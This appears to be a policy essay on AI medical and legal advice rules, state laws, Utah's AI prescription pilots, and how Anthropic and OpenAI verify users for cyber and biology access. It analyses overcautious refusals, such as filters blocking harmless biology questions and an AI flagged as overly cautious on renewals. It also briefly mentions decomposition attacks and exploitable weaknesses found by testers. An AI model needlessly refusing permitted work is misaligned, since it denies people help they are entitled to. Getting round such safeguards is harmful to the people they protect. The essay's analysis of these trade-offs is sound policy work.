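A patient needs a doctor's prescription to get blood pressure tablets, but can ask a chatbot how much to take without anyone's permission. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of what it told them. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) cite these figures in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* and point out that some patients have no doctor to ask. Whether patients should have to go through a licensed professional to get a model's advice depends on how good the advice is, how well they can use it, and what they would do without it.

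### How well people use the advice

In a 2024 study that Etkin and Joralemon describe, researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could safely take Paxlovid, a Covid drug, with verapamil, which treats high blood pressure. ChatGPT reported no interaction. But Paxlovid slows the body's breakdown of verapamil, which can make the patient's blood pressure fall dangerously low. Nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers to drug questions in the study were incomplete or wrong. Newer models probably do much better.

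But a better model may help less than one would expect. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or whatever source that person would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose care about as well and named a relevant condition more often. The chatbot users did poorly partly because they left out symptoms and didn't always pick up the chatbot's correct suggestions.

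Those models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and the participants were imagining an illness, so the exact numbers may not apply to a sick person using a current model. The study is evidence against the claim that chatbots of that generation left people better informed. It is weaker evidence for requiring a doctor's involvement, because it didn't compare the participants with patients who had seen a doctor.

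People also have trouble noticing bad answers. In an experiment that Etkin and Joralemon cite, lay participants couldn't reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers, and they trusted both about equally. So a good part of what a doctor adds may be the questions she asks, since a patient who doesn't know that verapamil matters won't think to mention it.

### What the developers' own rules allow

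By early October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reported that ChatGPT would keep answering medical and legal questions, although many people had taken the rule to mean it would stop. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, read the change as essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability.

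The current wording of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, is narrower and forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional. This rule covers a company that builds a dosing app with no clinician involved, but not a patient who asks about his own tablets. The policies also forbid suggesting that the AI holds a licence. A separate rule requires human review before anyone automates a high-stakes medical or legal action, so an agent may explain a prescription but shouldn't change one unsupervised.

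It is a bit odd that the company with the dosing app needs a pharmacist when the patient can get much the same advice from ChatGPT directly. A possible defence is that people rely more on a product sold as medical. But an operator may also know far more about the patient than OpenAI does, so the rule is stricter for a party that could sometimes give better advice.

The usage policies bind customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also each published a document describing how their models should behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should give useful information on medical and legal questions, but not regulated advice, and should suggest a professional where appropriate. Operators can change that default, but users can't. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets users decide more. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Anthropic wants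 Claude to err on the side of that person's autonomy. Users can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided nothing indicates that they are at risk.

Anthropic trusts operators more than users because operators have accepted Anthropic's usage policies and taken responsibility for their products. A hospital that tells Claude its users are nurses can reasonably expect franker answers about maximum doses than an unknown user who says he is a nurse. But no operator may stop Claude from pointing a user to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk.

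That limit on operators makes sense because an operator's interests can conflict with the user's. A company selling slimming pills, for example, would have a reason to switch off warnings about them. The case for trusting users less is weaker when the risk falls mainly on the user. A patient who pretends to be a nurse to learn about his own dose mostly endangers himself, so he should probably have more control over warnings than the Model Spec gives him.

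### Who owes the patient a warning

The learned intermediary doctrine lets a drug maker warn the prescriber instead of the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the effect of AI advice on this doctrine depends on where the doctor is in the process.

Suppose a hospital's record system uses AI to flag drug interactions or suggest doses to the doctor. The doctor still decides what to tell the patient, so the doctrine may protect the AI developer from a claim that it failed to warn the patient. That protection is reasonable only if the doctor can check the suggestion. If the system recommends half the usual dose and cites a kidney test, she can look at the test. But a model can invent a plausible-sounding chain of evidence, and *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on AI and misdiagnosis, argues that a busy clinician is less able than the developer to catch this.

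When a chatbot advises the patient directly, there is no doctor to receive the warning, so the reason for protecting the developer no longer applies, just as it didn't for the maker of the polio vaccine at mass clinics. Etkin and Joralemon think developers face a real and growing risk of liability, but they don't claim to know whether courts will use strict product liability, negligence or some other theory. There is little precedent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court held that a chatbot can count as a product in a defective-design claim, despite the company's disclaimers, and the case settled before any appeal.

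It's also unclear what an adequate warning would be. A drug maker can tell patients how often a drug damages the eyes. A developer can say that its model is sometimes wrong, but patients need to know which answers are wrong, and the developer usually can't tell them. A general disclaimer would not have helped someone about to combine Paxlovid and verapamil.

Etkin and Joralemon are more concerned with the doctor who sees the patient afterwards. They argue that ordinary malpractice law may come to require her to ask whether he has used a chatbot for advice about his medicines. Doctors already have to ask what a patient takes, but that can miss a drug he stopped on a chatbot's advice or one he is thinking of starting. The extra question takes almost no time, and patients often don't volunteer this information. In a survey of nearly 1,700 American physicians, 29% said no patient had ever told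 them about using AI. Still, the question can't help a patient until his appointment, which may be six weeks away.

### Illinois and New York

An Illinois act requiring a professional for therapy became law on 1 August 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025). Nobody may use AI to make therapeutic decisions, but licensed therapists may use it for support work, according to the state's licensing department (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). Support work includes scheduling, billing and record-keeping (Baker Botts, *Illinois Enacts First in the Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*). Each confirmed violation carries a fine of up to $10,000 (IDFPR, 2025).

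The purpose clause of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* also includes respect for community and faith-based support, so the state doesn't require a licence for everyone who listens to a troubled person. That makes a general chatbot hard to classify, because someone may talk to one about her divorce every night without anybody having offered her therapy. If the act removes products sold as therapy and she can't afford a therapist, she may use a general chatbot that nobody built for the purpose.

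New York's legislators began with a much broader proposal and then narrowed it. The original Assembly text, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), would have barred chatbots from "providing any medical or psychological advice". A Senate version covered "substantive" responses that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave them, and it let users sue for damages, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. A New York State Bar Association committee supported the legislation in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins.

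The New York State Senate amended its bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), in May 2026. The new text would bar an operator from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be illegal for a human. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, and telling users that they are talking to a machine would not excuse the operator. The bill is still a proposal. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, and it was still there in early September.

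The narrower bill seems better. A patient who thinks he is talking to a doctor hasn't chosen to do without one, so even someone who objects to paternalism can support a ban on AI posing as a doctor. The original Assembly text would have denied him the advice even if he knew he was talking to an AI.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah has let AI do part of a prescriber's job. In January 2026, the state signed a twelve-month agreement with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. State officials waived the rules that would have prevented this, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

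After the patient proves his identity and names the drug, the AI system checks his earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in his health, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). It can then recommend another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

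Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of those cases. In roughly 6 of every 100 requests, then, the AI recommended a renewal that the reviewing doctor disagreed with, and in about 9 the doctor considered it overly cautious.

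These figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the doctors who judged the system worked for Doctronic. The company also reports that in 97% of cases at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate, a lenient test because a renewal passes even if the other doctor wanted more information. The state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months in, reports that officials had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker could exploit.

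Utah's medical licensing board complained in April that it had learned of the pilot only after the agreement, and it asked for an immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Utah continued the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

In October the state went further and let the company Nolla Health offer AI-written first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, and then a sample of at least 10% each month. Acne treatment is a sensible place to start because the most likely side effects are redness and dry skin. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two other pilots began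 at the same time. In one, the company August AI will refill long-term medicines after screening for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts.

Every Nolla prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no person writes it. The learned intermediary doctrine relies on a clinician's individual judgement, which a name on a form doesn't provide. Once doctors review only a sample of the prescriptions, a drug maker would be unwise to assume that warning the named clinician is enough. Etkin and Joralemon mention Utah's renewals but leave the legal questions about them to others.

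### The patient's question under three rules

Suppose the patient's readings at home are still high, and he asks a chatbot whether he can take two tablets a day instead of one.

If the chatbot refuses to answer and refers the man to his doctor, it can't give him a wrong dose, but the refusal protects him only if he follows the referral. At noon this is a minor inconvenience, because he can phone a pharmacist, who may have a record of his other drugs. At midnight he may take the second tablet without learning that it could make him faint. He can also ask a different chatbot.

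If the chatbot informs and warns, it should first ask about his other medicines and his kidneys. Then it can give the dose range on the label, explain what too much would do, and suggest that he phone the pharmacist before changing anything. He may still leave something out, as people did in Bean and colleagues' experiment, and the chatbot may still be wrong. But he will know more than before, which matters most to a patient who was going to decide on his own anyway.

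A third rule would let him waive the warning by saying that he has read about the risks and just wants the number. An adult should be able to skip warnings he has already received, partly because people stop reading a caution they see every time. But he can only waive a risk he knows about. If his tablet is verapamil and he later mentions that he has started Paxlovid, the chatbot should still tell him about the interaction. The waiver also shouldn't excuse the developer for a false answer, such as a wrong dose, because the user accepted only the risks of the drug.

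The best default seems to be for the chatbot to inform and warn, and to let adults waive warnings they have already understood. Refusal is easier to defend for a drug whose useful dose is close to a fatal one, but even then the chatbot can safely repeat the dose his doctor prescribed. No professional has to approve the conversation, and his doctor still controls the supply. If he doubles his dose, he will run out in half the time and have to explain why. Doctronic's system couldn't approve the higher dose, because it can't change doses. If the tablets are his mother's, he can't waive the warnings for her.

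Much the same reasoning applies to someone sued over a debt, who would usually have no help if the chatbot refused. A wrong answer could still make her miss a deadline, so the chatbot should explain her options, ask for the dates on her papers, and direct her to free legal help.

### Minors and people in crisis

All of this, like Mill's and Feinberg's arguments, assumes an adult who is thinking clearly. A chatbot that only reads text often can't tell whether the user is one.

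A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 requires chatbot companies to find out users' ages and to treat each user as a minor until they have confirmed that the user is an adult, according to Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*. A chatbot may not claim a professional relationship with a child, help a child self-harm or use drugs, or discourage the child from asking parents or professionals for help. Companies must offer at least one way to prove age that doesn't rely entirely on government ID. Engadget says the law takes effect six months after signing, but the Associated Press, in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, gives the date as 1 January.

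Referral is a better rule for a fifteen-year-old than for the patient, because a parent is usually nearby. But it isn't enough, since some teenagers ask a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents. If a girl that age asks whether she has used her asthma inhaler too often today, the chatbot should tell her what the label allows and when to get urgent help. It should also tell her to find an adult, and it should not let her waive the warnings.

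Someone in crisis and someone worried about his blood pressure may use the same words to ask for the largest dose they can take. The New York Governor's Office's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards* explains that, since November 2025, the state has required companies that run AI companions, which simulate friends or partners, to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. A general chatbot should do the same. If there are signs of danger, it should ask the user directly whether he is thinking of hurting himself, give him someone to call, and withhold the lethal amount, even if he has waived every warning. Someone who only wants to lower his blood pressure can answer the question in a few seconds. Refusing everyone who asks about a maximum dose would do far more harm, because most of them are probably trying to stay below it.

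Asking may be harder with children. New York's new law also bars chatbots from asking minors unprompted emotional questions. Legislators were presumably thinking of companion chatbots that try to build intimacy, but a cautious company might stop its chatbot from ever asking a fifteen-year-old how she is feeling. The chatbot could then miss a girl in distress who would have told it if asked.

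## How AI developers verify users for cyber and biology work

Some AI developers check who a user is before they relax their safeguards for requests that could seriously hurt strangers. Asking a security tester whether she has permission to attack a website reveals almost nothing, because a criminal would also say yes. Self-reports are more useful when the user has good reason to tell the truth, as when a chatbot asks a patient which other medicines he takes. OpenAI and Anthropic both verify users for cybersecurity and biology work, and both changed their rules during 2026.

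### The ideas behind the programmes

When Toby Shevlane argued for hosted models in 2022, an approach he called structured access, developers mostly chose between publishing a model and keeping it private. A developer that hosts its model can give different users access to different capabilities, but it still has to determine who should get which ones.

Wybitul proposed in 2025 that developers match credentials to categories of output. The developer sorts what its model can produce by type of risk and decides which verified credentials open each category. For example, it might class the answer to Wybitul's question about viral surface proteins as advanced virology and release it only to a user who has shown that she works in that field. Her stated reason for wanting it matters much less. Her credential wouldn't give her access to exploit code, which might instead require a penetration tester's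 certificate. The scheme might also blunt decomposition attacks, which split a harmful request into smaller ones, but only if the answers to the smaller requests still fall into a restricted category.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which deals only with cybersecurity, proposes that developers promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. It says a few defenders should still get access to the most dangerous capabilities, so that they can prepare for when attackers have similar ones.

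A developer can follow more than one of these policies with the same model. Since September 2026, anyone may use Fable to look for software flaws, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains. If a user asks Fable for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), Anthropic passes the request to one of its less capable Opus models. Only verified users can send exploit requests to Mythos.

### Project Glasswing

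Anthropic started near the strict end of that scale. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for the general public, to a small group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). The project had about 50 participants at first, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later described the aim as giving defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

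In June Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to 150 more organisations in fields such as power, water and health care. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that this brought the total to about 200 and that Anthropic wouldn't name the new organisations. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

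In a closed group, the developer knows every member, and people outside the group can benefit too. When a company like Microsoft fixes a hole in its software, the fix protects millions of people who have never used the model. But a small company that built its own website gets little from this, because its flaws are unique to that site and nobody in the group is looking for them.

Anthropic presented the closed programme as a stopgap. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards both strong and precise enough to stop people misusing the model's cyber abilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone. This was consistent with the earlier statement because Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, and they blocked dual-use security work, including most of what an honest tester would ask for.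 Anthropic said it was keeping the less restricted version, Mythos 5, for Glasswing members and offering it in collaboration with the US government. The government had real influence over the programme, and the White House at one point refused to let it grow.

Google, which also gave security specialists its newest models first, has a programme of its own called Fairwind.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, has two tiers. OpenAI recommends one of them, Daybreak Blue, for most security teams. Blue reduces refusals for defensive jobs such as analysing malware, ranking newly found flaws by urgency and checking that a patch works. The reduction applies only to some models, including GPT-6 Sol but not GPT-6.2 Astra.

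Daybreak Red covers writing exploits and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to see whether a real intruder could get in. It reduces refusals on the newest general models and adds models that OpenAI built for security work. Users need further approval for the latest of these, GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of what such tiers change in practice. They date from May, when the programme had an earlier form. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers something harmless, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. For an approved user, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. In the second, the user wants to run the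 exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 offers even an approved user only defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, prepares the attack and tests it on a local copy.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and said the model wasn't meant to be much more capable. So at that point, moving up a tier gave a user more permission but little extra capability, as moving from Fable to Mythos does.

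Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and verify their identity. OpenAI also requires them to register at least two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key that they plug in or tap. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. The sign-in rules make it harder for a criminal who can't pass an identity check to steal the account of someone who has.

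Organisations applying to OpenAI must describe their security work and say which workspace they will use. OpenAI weighs several factors, including the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Paying more doesn't guarantee approval. Members may not resell access or build it into a product, and they may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

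### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to have a single tier, which covered only the company's Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, Anthropic split the program into three tiers and added Mythos to each.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, ranking and validating flaws | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
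| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the model as available to vetted organisations, but under the programme's rules, an independent researcher with Defense Access can also use it. This is a large change from April, when only members of about 50 organisations had access.

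An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes her work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant really does this kind of work, and the evidence depends on who is applying:

- An established testing firm needs one item in its own name. This could be an accreditation from an industry body such as CREST, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.
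- A smaller firm with none of those has to have registered as a business at least a year ago, have public information about its testing services, and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a client reference or a redacted contract or report from the past year.
- A company with its own attack team has to prove that it runs a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate. It names the team's leader, shows evidence of the team's skill, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance.

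All three kinds of applicant also attest that they run background checks and that testers work on devices the organisation controls. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, such as one to a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

For Specialized Access, an applicant must show that it is allowed to test critical systems and must list what it couldn't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators only need to defend their grid.

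Checks continue after approval. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and for Mythos it keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default. Some organisations have an exemption for internal use. Anthropic also plans a system that would store the data on the customer's own cloud servers and leave any human review to the customer by default. Retained data is a little like Mill's poison register, except that someone may review it before anyone is harmed.

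Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This condition gives members some protection, but Anthropic decides whether it has been met. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Reapplying works well for someone who left out a document, but it does little for someone who thinks Anthropic's standards are wrong, because Anthropic also reviews the second application.

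### The freelance tester applies

A security tester who works alone wants code to find out whether an intruder could exploit a flaw in her client's login page. At OpenAI, she buys a security key, verifies her identity and applies for Blue access. If OpenAI approves her, several models will help her judge how serious the flaw is and check her client's fix.

She may still not get the code. In OpenAI's May example, an approved user got an exploit to run on a test server, and she needs a similar proof. But OpenAI now lists exploit development and validation under Red, which individuals can't apply for, though a few have it as exceptions. She could form a company and apply as a business, but OpenAI describes its criteria so generally that she can't easily predict whether a one-person firm would pass.

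Anthropic would probably accept her for Defense Access within days, and she could then use Mythos. Defense Access covers validating a flaw, but writing exploits falls under Red Team Access. Her request could fall under either, since the usual way to validate a login flaw is to try to get in.

Her bigger problem is that the job is for a client. Anthropic's approval covers a member's own systems and independent research, including bug bounties, in which a company pays anyone who reports a flaw in its products. Work for customers needs a separate approval. So she could look for flaws in a large company's website, hoping for a reward, but couldn't use the same access to test the website of the small company that hired her. There is some reason for this distinction, because a company that runs a bounty has publicly invited testers, whereas only the tester and her client know about their contract.

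The separate approval is for what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which a member's staff use the model and the customer sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. That describes her job rather well, but the application form asks for a company officer to sign off, so Anthropic seems to have had firms in mind. She would also still have only the Defense tier.

She would have to apply for Red Team Access as a business. Anthropic's route for small firms requires two certified testers, and she is one person. She could use the route for established firms, which has no minimum size, if her company had a recent CVE credit in its own name. She would still need the security controls, an Enterprise or API account, and the approval for client work. Her client can't apply for her, because Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

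A competitor with thirty staff and a CREST accreditation can satisfy most of these rules with documents it already has. The simplest way for the freelancer to get the full capability may be to join such a firm. But her client's secrets would be no more private there, because retention exemptions don't cover work for customers. Prompts about an unpatched vulnerability would normally stay on Anthropic's servers for a month.

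### Results without the model

Another way to help a client is to give them the result without giving them access to the model. A dishonest user who can talk to a model can try to steer it. In its August announcement, Anthropic argued that the risk is much lower if the user can only receive a particular product, such as a patch.

In Anthropic's own tool, Claude Security, a business customer chooses a code repository and Mythos scans it for weaknesses. The customer gets a list of findings, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. The customer cannot ask Mythos to attack anything. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their products on the same terms.

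This arrangement seems very sensible for patches, which mostly help defenders. A list of findings is riskier, because it would help an attacker if other people's computers ran the same code. The arrangement doesn't work at all for the tester's request, since the finished product she wants is the exploit.

### Biology

Anthropic reports in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its new filters interrupted harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than the filters it launched with Fable 5. Queries about life-science research and development still went to Opus, an older model, so a professional developing a drug gets a less capable model than a pupil asking about cells, whose question goes to Anthropic's strongest public model.

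In August, Anthropic cited "potential dual-use risks" as the reason for its restrictions. Answers to elementary questions give a would-be attacker almost nothing beyond what a textbook contains. A strong model makes a difference on professional questions, but some of these overlap with what a weapon-maker would need to know. Because a filter can't reliably separate professionals' questions from weapon-makers', Anthropic blocks nearly the whole field and restores access for known users.

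Outsiders can't easily check how much of this caution is necessary. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the company's next tier of chemical and biological risk, and kept the previous model's restrictions. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that this judgement relied largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic had let third parties review some other risks but disclosed no independent assessment of this one. The reviewers want one so that the public knows how dangerous the model is. Biologists who suspect that the restrictions are too tight would need the same assessment.

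Some biologists may lose less from the restriction than they fear. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The gap was wider on a cybersecurity test, at 76.3% to 67.6%. These are the developer's own results on single tasks, and a researcher interrupted by Opus's safeguards would get worse results than these. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports work that Anthropic's own scientists did partly with Mythos while the company blocked customers from using its most capable model for life-science research.

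Outside biologists got access slowly. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that Anthropic planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. Anthropic also told applicants for its rare-disease grants that projects likely to trip the filters "may be eligible for exemptions". By late August it had enrolled the first participants in what became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. On 1 September, other researchers still had to wait. Life scientists can apply as of Mythos 5.2 in November. The programme relaxes only the biology safeguards, so participants can't use it to write exploits.

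OpenAI has several access routes for biologists, most of them for organisations. One lets them use its ordinary models with fewer restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants have to prove who they are, whom they work for and that they may apply on its behalf. The research also has to fit the institution's mission, so a marketing agency would find it harder than a university's virology department to justify questions about viral proteins. OpenAI leaves part of the supervision to the customer, which has to name someone to watch for misuse by insiders and report any misuse within 24 hours.

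OpenAI keeps its strongest biology models in a separate family called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work, such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and a Research tier for frontier work. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, presumably because it has checked them less. The newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available only to a limited set of organisations in the Research tier.

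Access to GPT-Rosalind has also widened since the summer. It left its preview stage on 11 September 2026, and eligible organisations anywhere can now apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). University labs without an institutional agreement have a separate plan, but only in the United States. There are also two smaller schemes. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, describes one for vetted developers who build tools against pandemics. The other is for institutions that already have a service agreement. They apply through their account representative, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company looks at their biosafety and security controls.

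An independent security researcher can apply to OpenAI in her own name, but an independent biologist generally can't. This difference is probably justified, because many good security researchers work alone with a laptop, while most biologists need a laboratory, which usually belongs to an institution that can vouch for them. At worst, biological misuse could also do much more harm than most website flaws. But the rule excludes retired virologists and consultants between contracts, regardless of their records.

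OpenAI's terms for biology customers give the company more freedom than Anthropic keeps in its cyber programme. OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services or business. That includes ending access without a refund, even if the customer has broken no rules. A lab halfway through a two-year project would therefore have good reason to keep a second supplier.

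### What the credentials decide

Some of the evidence in these programmes comes from bodies outside AI. A passport office confirms a person's name, a companies register confirms that a firm exists, and an auditor checks the firm's security controls. Anthropic's Red Team tier relies on such bodies most and comes closest to what Wybitul proposed. A testing firm can tell fairly well from the requirements whether it has the right documents.

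Other evidence is the applicant's word. Organisations attest that they run background checks, and company attack teams confirm that somebody approves each test. A false statement can cost them their access, which will worry an established firm more than someone who only needs the model for a week. (How often dishonest users get through is a separate problem.)

After that, the developer uses its own judgement. Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval even to a firm that meets the criteria on one of its lists. OpenAI decides who would strengthen the security "ecosystem" and whether a biology project is legitimate. Each company also sets the tiers and decides which requests belong in them, regardless of outside credentials. The US government helps review Specialized Access and helped build the life-sciences programme, but outside credentials don't determine who gets access in either case.

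According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), for decades a security firm's advantage came mostly from its talent, data and infrastructure. Now it also depends on access to models, and therefore on Anthropic and OpenAI, which offer security tools of their own.

Giving outside credentials more weight would make decisions easier to predict, but it wouldn't show whether a client had agreed to the tester's work. A certificate in offensive security shows only that she knows how to break into a computer, and a passport shows only who she is. Her contract shows that the client agreed to a specific test, and both companies could ask to see it before each job. OpenAI instead makes permission a condition of use, and Anthropic asks a small firm for one redacted document from the past year.

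## How well access restrictions separate honest users from dangerous ones

A filter can't distinguish an honest security tester from a criminal who sends the same text, so developers use verification to restore access for some of the users it blocks. How well this works depends on how many honest users are still turned away for each dangerous user stopped. Because dangerous users are probably very rare, that number can be high even if the filter is accurate.

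### An invented example

Suppose a million people use a model and ten of them are malicious. A safeguard blocks 95% of the malicious users and 1% of the honest ones. (These numbers are invented.) On average it stops 9.5 malicious users and about 10,000 honest ones, so it is worth having only if preventing one misuse justifies about 1,050 wrongful refusals.

If a verification programme clears 80% of the honest users whom the safeguard blocked, about 2,000 remain blocked. If it also wrongly clears 10% of the malicious users whom the safeguard caught, the number of wrongful refusals per misuse averted falls to about 234. That number doubles if half of the malicious users who are stopped get the same help elsewhere.

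| | Misuses averted | Honest users refused | Refusals per misuse averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard alone | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| With verification | 8.55 | 2,000 | 234 |
| With verification, if half find a substitute | 4.275 | 2,000 | 468 |

Whether it is worth refusing 468 honest requests to stop one attempted misuse depends on how much harm the misuse would do. If each refusal costs an honest user $20 in lost time, stopping one attempt costs about $9,400. But many malicious users would have failed anyway. If one in ten would have broken into a company's website, preventing one break-in costs about $94,000, which may be more than the break-in would have cost a small company. If only one in 10,000 would have released a dangerous virus, preventing one release costs about $94 million, far less than a serious epidemic would cost. So a restriction with the same error rates can be justified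 for virology but not for exploit code.

The least certain assumption is that ten users are malicious. If a hundred were, every number in the last column would be ten times smaller. Nobody knows the true figure, because the most successful malicious users go undetected.

The example also leaves out the burden of applying for access. If applying is a quarter as burdensome as being refused, counting it for the 8,000 people whom the programme cleared doubles the total burden on honest users. On the other hand, the example also ignores that honest users can find substitutes too, such as the older model that answers when a filter blocks a question to Fable.

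### What developers count as a mistake

Anthropic says that its cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, produce 60% fewer false positives than the previous ones. Anthropic uses "false positive" only for blocked uses that the filter isn't intended to block, so the figure leaves out some false refusals. For example, the filter is intended to block exploit code. If it blocks a request for exploit code from a freelance tester with a signed contract, Anthropic doesn't count that as a false positive, although the request was legitimate.

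The announcement also describes the 60% as a fall in interventions per session for people using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. That is a different measure, because some interventions are correct. Part of the fall came from a policy change that lets Fable users look for software flaws. This helps defenders, but it doesn't show that the filter got better at recognising them. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the fall could be from 1% to 0.4% or from 50% to 20%.

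The 85% cut in interruptions to elementary biology questions is also Anthropic's own figure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A filter that first blocks nearly everything has many easy mistakes to correct. The updated filter still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

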